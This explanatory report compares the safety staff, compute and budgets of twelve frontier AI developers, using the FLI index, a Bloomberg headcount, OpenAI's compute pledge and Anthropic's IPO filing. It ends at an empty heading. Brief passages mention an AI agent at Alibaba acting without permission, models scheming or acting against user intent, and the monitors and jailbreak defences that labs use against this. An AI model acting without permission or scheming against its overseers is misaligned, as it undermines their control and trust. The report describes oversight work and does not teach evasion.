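# Comparing the staff, compute and money that frontier AI developers devote to safety

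## What counts as a developer's safety resources?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It devotes most of its effort to making those models more capable and selling access to them, and some to preventing harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Safety resourcing means the staff, computing power ("compute") and money that a developer devotes to preventing such harm. Outsiders compare companies on it because a company can promise to take safety seriously without spending anything on it. The comparison is difficult because developers publish few figures and define "safety" differently.

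### The twelve developers

Five of the developers compared here have American owners, one is French and six are Chinese.

| Developer | What it is | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco maker of the Claude models | Public shareholders since November 2026, with Amazon and Google among the largest; the founders hold special voting rights |
| OpenAI | San Francisco maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it; Microsoft and other investors hold large stakes |
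| Google DeepMind | The AI division behind the Gemini models | Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Meta | Social media company that builds the Muse models and, before them, Llama | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Maker of the Grok models, founded by Elon Musk in 2023 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company |
| Mistral | Paris maker of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify | Its founders and private investors |
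| DeepSeek | Hangzhou maker of open-weight models | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, controls it |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group that builds the Qwen models | Public shareholders |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Beijing maker of the GLM models, with roots in Tsinghua University | Public shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Beijing maker of the Kimi models | Its founders and private investors, Alibaba among them |
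| MiniMax | Shanghai maker of language and video models | Public shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| ByteDance | The company behind TikTok and Douyin, which builds the Doubao models | Its founders, staff and private investors |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are standalone labs, meaning that AI models are their main business. Google DeepMind and the model teams at Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance are part of much larger technology companies. xAI began as a standalone lab but now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it SpaceXAI.

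One column can't fully describe a developer's ownership. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's registered name as "Anthropic, PBC". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The seven co-founders jointly direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and an independent body elects most of the board, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company then raised a record $81.3 billion from the public. Google and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD bought more shares alongside the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. So Google's parent, Alphabet, owns one frontier developer outright and is among the top shareholders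 of a rival.

### Staff, compute and money

Outsiders can count staff more easily than compute or money, using team pages, job profiles and the author lists of papers. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time. Two engineers who each spend half their week on safety make one FTE. Compute is the processor time that experiments, tests and filters use, measured either in chip-hours or as a fraction of the company's total compute. Money covers salaries, grants to outside researchers, fees for external testers and the compute bill.

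The three resources overlap because a safety budget includes spending on compute. Adding a developer's safety compute to its safety budget would count many of the same dollars twice. Daily Sabah noted that computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense.

Compute is also the hardest of the three to attribute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. The same training run can make a model more useful to customers and better at refusing dangerous requests, and there is no accounting rule for dividing its compute between the two. Other compute is clearly used for safety but doesn't show up in a headcount. OpenAI described one such use in its answers to the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies' safety practices by an expert panel. The company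 monitors its standard internal coding agents (models that write and execute code on their own) with a frontier-class reasoning model set to its maximum effort. This model reads the agents' full conversation histories for signs that they are acting against a user's intent. Such a system could use a great deal of compute but need only a few engineers to maintain it.

This report defines safety resources as what a developer itself devotes to preventing harm from its own models. In the same survey, OpenAI pointed to its parent foundation, which has promised to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months of March 2026, with "AI resilience" as one core focus. Some of that money will pay for independent testing and safety research. This report doesn't count the programme, because the foundation makes the investment, not OpenAI, and the foundation's wider $25 billion commitment also covers curing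 disease.

### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Headcounts usually combine the two groups as the most forward-looking part of the field, and much of their output has no immediate use in a product.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or give someone serious help in causing it. Evaluators may first remove the model's refusals so that they don't hide what it can do.

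Safeguards staff build and run the filters, monitoring and account enforcement that protect a deployed model. For example, they might build a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents or ban accounts that run scams.

Security and compliance is the broadest category. Security staff protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Compliance staff handle audits, incident reports and legal duties. At Chinese developers, this category also includes content security, which keeps a model's outputs within legal and political limits.

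People reasonably disagree about how many of these to count. Someone whose main worry is a future model that escapes human control will count alignment, interpretability and perhaps dangerous-capability evaluation, but will regard a spam filter as ordinary business. Someone who worries about today's users will want to include the staff who deal with current harms. Security is the hardest to classify, because a company would guard its trade secrets even if it cared nothing for safety. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba, for example, with a two-layered strategy, with one layer in the team that builds Qwen and the other in the group's security team. That security team serves a whole e-commerce and cloud business, so it can't sensibly count in full as AI safety staff, and nobody outside the company knows what fraction should.

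The institute's own survey takes a fairly narrow line. It asks about "technical AI safety teams", and its examples include:

- scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models on work too hard to check directly)
- dangerous-capability evaluation
- interpretability
- AI control (limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developers)

Companies are instructed to count only researchers and research engineers, to count each person once under their primary team, and to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Z.ai was the only respondent to give a number for its team, and despite these instructions, the team it named works on immediate product safety.

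### Amounts, shares and a worked example

An absolute amount is a quantity, such as 200 safety staff or a million chip-hours. A safety share is the fraction of a developer's total staff, compute or money that goes to safety, such as safety staff divided by all staff.

The size of a company's safety team and its share of staff can rank the same companies in opposite orders. For example, a hypothetical technology group of 150,000 people might have an AI division of 6,000, with 240 working on safety, while a standalone lab of 1,500 has 150 safety staff. The group has the larger team, but the lab has the larger share, at 10% of its staff compared with 4% of the group's AI division or 0.16% of the whole group. The whole-group percentage mostly reflects how many people work in other businesses, such as advertising or warehousing, so the AI division is the fairer denominator when its headcount is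 available.

The absolute amount of resources limits what a safety team can attempt, since an experiment on a frontier model needs a certain number of people and chips however big the rest of the company is. The share is a better guide to the developer's priorities, and to whether safety staff can keep up with the colleagues whose work they have to check. As a lab grows, the amount can rise while the share falls. If the lab above doubles to 3,000 people and raises its safety staff from 150 to 225, its safety share drops from 10% to 7.5%.

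Definitions can move the figure even more. The company in the next table is imaginary, as are all its numbers. It employs 4,000 people.

| What counts as safety | Staff in the added category | Running total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research only | 80 | 80 | 2% |
| Plus dangerous-capability evaluation | 40 | 120 | 3% |
| Plus safeguards work | 200 | 320 | 8% |
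| Plus security and compliance | 160 | 480 | 12% |

The share of the company's staff counted as working on safety rises from 2% to 12% without any hiring. A critic could truthfully cite the first figure and the company's press office the second.

The safety share also depends on the denominator and on how part-time work is counted. If 1,600 of the 4,000 staff are technical, the 80 researchers make up 5% of technical staff. If 100 product engineers each spend a quarter of their time on safety, an FTE count adds 25 to the widest total, bringing it to 505, or 12.6% of all staff. The Future of Life Institute's rule would count none of these engineers, because their primary team is not a safety team. A comparison between two developers therefore means little unless both figures cover the same kinds of work. A twofold or threefold gap between figures from different sources may come only from different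 definitions.

### The FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index is the closest thing to a common measure. FLI published the Summer 2026 edition in July 2026, and no Winter 2026 edition had appeared by 4 December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a similarly named index on 1 December. That index scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and does not grade companies' practices.

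For the Summer edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. It chose them by their models' standing on a public leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier systems and their region, and left out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains.

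The table shows the results beside the scores from the previous (2025) edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | Yes |
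| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not included | No |

Letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI lost its C+ over three hundredths of a point, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Small changes between the editions mean very little, since FLI had added one new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the winter. The falls of about half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

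The grades are not quite a ranking of effort, because none of the 37 indicators is a headcount, a budget or a quantity of compute. The indicator for technical safety research tracks what companies publish, so a large team that keeps its results in-house would earn little credit there, whereas a handful of people can write a detailed safety framework. Grades also depend on decisions that require no staff, so a company could lose marks while expanding its safety team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

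Disclosure affects the whole comparison. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely reveal it. The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers also use the answers as evidence, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so some of the gap between these five and the rest must come from replying.

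The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is also a campaigning organisation. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said of the results that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios. FLI's newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* called a White House order against state AI laws "legally dubious". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement that FLI organised, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

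The outside panel gives some protection against bias, although FLI chose both the panel and the indicators. FLI wants stricter rules, so it has a motive to grade the whole industry low, but less of a motive to rank Meta above Z.ai. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the grades themselves, though a developer that publicly shares FLI's concern about existential risk starts with an advantage.

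## How much do the leading Western developers devote to safety?

None of the six Western developers is known to publish the total staff, compute or money that it devotes to safety. The best figure for staff is an outside count of safety workers at four labs, which the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). For compute, the only public share is one that OpenAI promised in 2023. For money, there is Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, from which The Indian Express picked out the company's main costs in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

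In the table, "unknown" marks a quantity for which neither the company nor an outsider has given a usable figure.

| Developer | Safety staff | Safety compute | Safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside estimate, March 2026: an unknown part of 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together | Company statement, July 2023: a promise of 20% of the compute it had secured by then | Unknown |
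| Anthropic | Outside estimate, March 2026: 119, which the company calls too low | Unknown | Unknown. Company statement, October 2026: $8.95 billion on all computing and infrastructure in six months |
| Google DeepMind | Outside estimate, March 2026: an unknown part of the same 254, in a workforce of about 4,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Company statement, July 2026: names of teams but no number | Unknown | Unknown |
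| xAI | Company statement, July 2025: four full-time equivalents | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The Bloomberg count

Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, found 373 people doing safety-related work among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4% of staff, according to Olson's column, syndicated in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson turned to the firm after the labs declined to give her their staff numbers. It crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

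Olson gave a separate figure only for Anthropic (119), which leaves 254 people for the other three companies. xAI had put its own team at four people the year before, so nearly all of the 254 probably work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some summaries of the column credit OpenAI with about 200, which would leave only about 50 at Google DeepMind. But that number isn't in the text that Mint printed and can't be traced, so it shouldn't be used to rank the two labs.

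Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, looking for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from harming users' mental health. This covers most of the four kinds of work described earlier, from alignment research to safeguards and security. Glass.ai also counted some doubtful cases in the labs' favour: people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). Most bug hunters aren't employees, so the 373 may include people who aren't among the 11,000.

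The method also misses people, as Olson acknowledged. At several labs "member of technical staff" is the standard title for researchers and engineers, and a profile that lists only that title doesn't show whether the person trains models or tests them for dangerous abilities. Other staff have no public profile, or haven't updated it since they changed teams. A crawler therefore wrongly includes some people and misses others, and Olson's column gives no error range.

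The next table starts from her figures and changes the assumptions. Only the first row is a finding, and the other rows show how much the result depends on assumptions that the public evidence can't settle.

| Assumption | Safety staff | All staff counted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count as published | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Only a third of the 373 do alignment, interpretability or dangerous-capability evaluation, and the rest don't count | 124 | 11,000 | 1.1% |
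| The 373 all count, but only technical staff belong in the denominator, and they are half the workforce | 373 | 5,500 | 6.8% |
| The crawler missed half of the safety staff | 746 | 11,000 | 6.8% |
| The crawler missed half, and only technical staff belong in the denominator | 746 | 5,500 | 13.6% |

Even in the row with the highest safety share, more than six technical employees do other work for each one who works on safety. The count is therefore good evidence that only a minority of technical employees at these labs work on safety, though it doesn't reliably establish an exact percentage.

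Safety's share of a lab's staff can also fall because the lab is hiring more salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If 5% of the people a lab hires outside sales work on safety, they make up about 4.2% of all hires when sales accounts for 17%, and about 3.5% when it accounts for 31%, even though the balance between safety and the rest of research and engineering hasn't changed. Some of the sales hires are engineers who help clients install the product, so counting only technical staff wouldn't fully remove the effect.

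### Why the estimates disagree

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. xAI didn't reply. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team contributing across the company. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams rather than a separate function.

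Anthropic could be right even if the count of 119 is not badly wrong. An engineer on the main training team may spend most of the week teaching Claude to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic would count this engineer as a safety worker because it goes by what people do all day. A count based on job titles or safety team membership would probably leave the engineer out.

Contributors to AI safety forums have made their own, much narrower estimates. They work from the labs' research agendas and publications, and count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Some readers found their numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small. The method leaves out anyone who works on safety part of the time, and its counts can quickly become outdated when a lab is growing.

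The forum estimates cover a narrow group of researchers, Olson's count adds security and product work that a crawler can recognise, and the labs want credit for safety work wherever it happens. These differences in definition can explain most of the dispute, but not why the labs won't publish their own figures. A company knows its own payroll, and Anthropic could release one number for its dedicated teams and another for everyone else whose main task is reducing risk.

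Olson suggested that the labs' silence is a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim, but this is weak evidence because, as she also noted, they are secretive about nearly everything, including how they build their models and what data they train on. A lab may also worry that rivals would use a detailed staff list for recruiting. Still, the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the labs' objection that the true number is higher, and without supporting evidence that objection shouldn't change the estimate much.

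Two of Olson's other examples are reasons not to rely on headcounts at all. Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude, had one primary author. A core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned the company's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. Olson cited both as small efforts that attract outsized attention, but they are equally examples of a few people producing something that mattered to the whole company, so a developer with twice the safety staff needn't have twice the results.

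### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

Asking companies directly has worked little better than using a crawler. In its last three surveys, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and say how large those teams were. The Western companies answered as follows.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mentioned several teams, no number | Named two leaders and seven subteams or projects, no number | Added an eighth, Preparedness, no number |
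| Anthropic | Did not answer the survey | Named four areas of work, no number | Named the same four, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not answer the survey | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Meta | Did not answer the survey | Did not answer the survey | Named its teams, no number |
| xAI | Four full-time equivalents | No answer to this question | Did not answer the survey |

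OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute index have become more informative. In the Summer 2025 edition, it gave one sentence about teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. By the winter, it named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment, and listed subteams and projects under them. These include interpretability and work against scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims).

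None of this establishes the size of the effort. An item on the list could represent three people or thirty. Because OpenAI listed subteams and projects together, the same researcher could also be counted under two items. The institute's instructions were meant to prevent such double counting.

Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in the winter, and again in the summer of 2026, Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability and safeguards, and a frontier red team (staff who probe new models for dangerous abilities), and said there were more. Meta, which first answered in 2026, named teams for preparedness, red teaming, alignment and AI security. Mistral has not answered the survey.

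xAI is the only Western company that has ever disclosed how many people it has working on safety. It reported three safety engineers and one person on product safety, which is very few for a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no number, though they almost certainly employ many more, so whether a company discloses a number is a poor guide to the size of its safety team.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

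In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. No other leading lab had committed a specific share of its compute to safety research.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. People often shorten this to "20% of OpenAI's compute", and Olson did much the same in her column. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it owed the team 20 units in total, or an average of 5 a year. If its holdings later grew to 1,000 units, it could keep the promise with 2% of them. Because the company was expanding fast, the promised amount was always likely to become a small share of its compute.

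The promise was also hard to check. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, and "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The four-year schedule also allowed it to provide little at first and more later. In early 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was on track because they didn't have the starting amount, the timetable or a record of use.

The team lasted less than a year. When Leike, one of its leaders, left in May 2024, he wrote publicly that it had at times struggled to get the compute it needed. Unnamed people familiar with the team told reporters that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for processors and had never given it anything close to 20%. These accounts are anonymous and may reflect former staff's grievances, but they fit Leike's public statement, and OpenAI could have answered them with a single figure. The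 company probably didn't keep its promise while the team existed.

OpenAI might still have spent that much on safety elsewhere in the company. It had employed many researchers on what it calls AGI safety since its founding, as Fortune (2024) noted in an August article about their departures. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. These researchers used compute too, as do the systems that now monitor OpenAI's coding agents. But the company has not given a total that would show whether all this adds up to the amount it promised in 2023.

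None of the six Western developers is known to have published a comparable figure since, and the Future of Life Institute's question covers staff, not compute. Part of the reason may be that a training run is hard to divide between usefulness and safety. Rival labs must also have noticed that the one company to name a percentage has had it quoted against it ever since.

### Money and Anthropic's prospectus

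Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public, is the most detailed financial account of a standalone Western lab so far. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which $8.95 billion went to computing and infrastructure. The remaining $8 billion or so covered everything else, including salaries, sales and legal work.

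Both parts include safety spending, but none of these figures shows it separately. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. The salaries of someone who studies deception in Claude and a colleague who makes Claude better at programming would normally both count as research and development. The chips they use may be in the same data centre and on the same bill.

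Apart from budgets, the filing contains plenty about safety. On the cover, Anthropic told investors that its legal structure fits its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik wrote that he found the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page document.

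After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thought that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the prospectus is a poor guide to how much Anthropic devotes to safety, because a company seeking investors has a reason not to advertise spending that earns them nothing.

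IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported that OpenAI was offering between $295,000 and $445,000 a year for a researcher in its Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from its models. At those rates, the 119 Anthropic staff in Olson's count would cost roughly $35 million to $53 million a year in wages, before any share awards. Over six months, that is between 0.1% and 0.16% of Anthropic's operating costs. If the true number of staff were five times as high, their wages at the top rate would still be less than 1% of those costs.

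Compute for safety work could easily cost more than the staff. One percent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the half-year is about $90 million, at least three times the six-month pay of those 119 people. The safety budget therefore depends much more on whether safety work takes 1% or 10% of Anthropic's compute than on whether the company has 119 or 300 safety staff, and there is no estimate of the compute share.

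The filing does include one sum for a public purpose. Anthropic committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI is changing economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This pays for economic research, so it doesn't count as safety spending here. It equals about two days of the payments Anthropic expected to make to SpaceXAI alone for computing capacity, which would reach about $3.1 billion a month once all of it was running in December 2026.

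A lack of cash does not limit Anthropic's safety budget. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had raised $141 billion before it went public and still had $131 billion of it. Chips and experienced researchers are harder to get at short notice, and safety teams compete for both with the teams that build and sell the product.

Even this much information is missing for the other two leading labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK reported a projected 2026 loss of $14 billion for OpenAI, but that figure covers the whole business, so safety spending can't be worked out from it. Google DeepMind's costs are part of Alphabet's accounts.

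### Delays and pauses as a safety cost

Some of the largest sacrifices developers make for safety may not show up in staff counts or budgets. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported, while it was racing to meet demand for Claude. It also told investors about recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI systems act autonomously, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after safety incidents.

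Anthropic has not said how much its delay cost. Its accounts show that it spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a delay left a tenth of that capacity idle for two weeks (both figures are assumptions), it would waste about $69 million, more than all 119 people in Olson's count are paid in a year. The real loss could be close to zero if the company used the chips to serve customers in the meantime, or far higher if a late release sent customers to a rival.

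How much of such a delay should count toward safety is debatable, since fixing security flaws also protects trade secrets. A company may also lose little by delaying if the new model wasn't ready to train. Still, a company that holds back its main product gives up something it values, and a comparison based only on headcounts would miss this.

Repairs after release raise the same difficulty. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that dangerous abilities might be discovered only once a model was in use, and that the company might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". Most of that expense would be compute and lost sales, and would appear as such in the accounts. Temporary staff transfers are also hard to see. A product engineer who spends three months closing security holes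 may keep the same job title, and neither a LinkedIn crawler nor a count by primary team would capture that work.

The labs have also limited what they will give up in this way. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down more broadly unless the whole industry does. The Future of Life Institute found similar conditions in the calls for restraint that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026. Both companies supported the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify.

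## What do Chinese developers devote to safety?

Z.ai is the only one of the six Chinese developers to have said how many people work on safety. In spring 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had "10+" technical full-time equivalents. None of the six appears to have disclosed how much money or compute it devotes to safety, and nobody seems to have crawled their staff profiles as Glass.ai did for four Western labs.

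| Developer | Safety staff | All staff | Safety work it has described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Company statement, spring 2026: "10+" technical FTEs | 883 in June 2025 | Jailbreak prevention, classifiers, monitoring of models in internal use |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Mostly in other businesses | Guard models, content checks, account enforcement |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Safety training data, a filter on its own service, safety tests of R1 |
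| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Automated attacks on Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Unknown | 385 in September 2025 | Very little |
| ByteDance | Unknown | Mostly in other businesses | Research on trustworthy models |

### Z.ai's Safety Center

"10+" is a loose minimum that could mean eleven people or nineteen. Z.ai described the center's work as immediate product safety. Its engineers try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), build classifiers that detect harmful text, and run what the company calls an online safety controller. Z.ai listed no other safety team in the survey, so it probably has no separate alignment or interpretability team, though a few people in its training teams may work on these problems.

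Z.ai reported 883 full-time employees at the end of June 2025, 657 of them in research and development, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Ten people would be 1.1% of all employees or 1.5% of research and development staff, and nineteen would be 2.2% or 2.9%. The company has probably grown since, which would lower these percentages. Glass.ai's figure of at most 3.4% for the Western labs covers more kinds of work than this one team does, which could explain the whole difference between that figure and Z.ai's percentages.

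Z.ai also reported spending about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025. Assuming ten safety engineers each cost a million yuan a year, their pay for those six months would be 5 million yuan, or 0.3% of that spending. As at Anthropic, the compute for safety work could easily cost more than the staff.

Some of Z.ai's other survey answers go well beyond product safety. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all inputs and outputs when its staff use its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. It also reported live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs, and formal rules for managing the risk of scheming in models it uses internally. Building and running all this would be a lot of work for ten engineers.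 But Z.ai chose its answers from a prewritten list, so they don't show how thorough any of these measures are.

Z.ai has published little about testing for dangerous capabilities. It told the institute that it released the same version of its flagship model that went through its final safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of those evaluations for GLM-5. The closest thing to a dangerous-capability test in the model's technical report is a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic also runs CyberGym as part of its assessment of cyber risk, but Z.ai reported its score without any such assessment.

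Later in 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Outside tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, gave grounds for caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called its safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Like the Western labs' delays, holding back GLM-5.3's weights was a sacrifice for safety that a count of safety staff would not include.

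### Alibaba's two layers

Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds Qwen and the group's security team, and has not given a number for either. Most of what it has published is about products.

The best documented of these is Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, which are small language models that check whether a conversation is safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents the models as a fix for two faults in earlier guards. Those guards typically labelled text only as safe or unsafe, although companies draw that line in different places. They also could not check an answer until it was complete, by which time a user watching the words appear could already have read the harmful part.

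Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which each company can treat as strictly as it likes. One version checks an answer while the main model is still generating it. The other checks whole prompts and answers. Qwen says developers can also use this second version to filter training data or to reward safe answers during reinforcement learning. Both versions come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

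That makes six models trained purely for safety, which is more than most developers have released. But they are far smaller than a flagship model, and a few engineers could plausibly train them. Running a guard model over millions of conversations may well cost more than building it, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed how widely it runs its own. Alibaba also offers the same technology to cloud customers as a service called AI Guardrails, so part of the cost is ordinary product development.

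Alibaba describes how it enforces its rules in *Model Governance*, a page on its corporate website. It relies on automated checks, human reviewers and reports from users, and can suspend the accounts of people who repeatedly break the rules. Human review implies paid staff, possibly many, but the page gives no staff or budget figures. The banned uses, grouped under six headings, include harm to minors, fraud and the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or school. The page lists terrorism under "harmful content" but does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

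The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of Qwen 3.5 Max for biological or cyber dangers. But its reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Some Alibaba staff evidently watch for such behaviour, though their job titles may not mention safety.

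### DeepSeek's disclosures in Nature

DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. It gave its fullest account of its safety work in a paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous in January 2025. *Nature* published the paper that September. The paper and its supplement include a safety report, and DeepSeek added detail on safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

DeepSeek said it trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, then used that model during training to steer R1 towards safe answers. It also described a risk-control system on its own chat service. A keyword filter picks out suspicious conversations, and another DeepSeek model then screens those to determine whether to block the reply.

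DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in dozens of languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rated the model as moderately safe without a separate filter, about as safe as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filter. People who download R1 don't get the filter. Most of these tests measure whether a model answers harmful questions, not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon.

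DeepSeek said the R1 training runs cost about $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model, but gave no separate figure for safety. Labelling 106,000 answers takes real effort, though a company can hire temporary workers or have a model do some of it. The disclosure is good evidence that DeepSeek had people working on safety in 2025, but it doesn't show how many. The company has disclosed less since then, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological or cyber testing for its V4 model.

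### Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance

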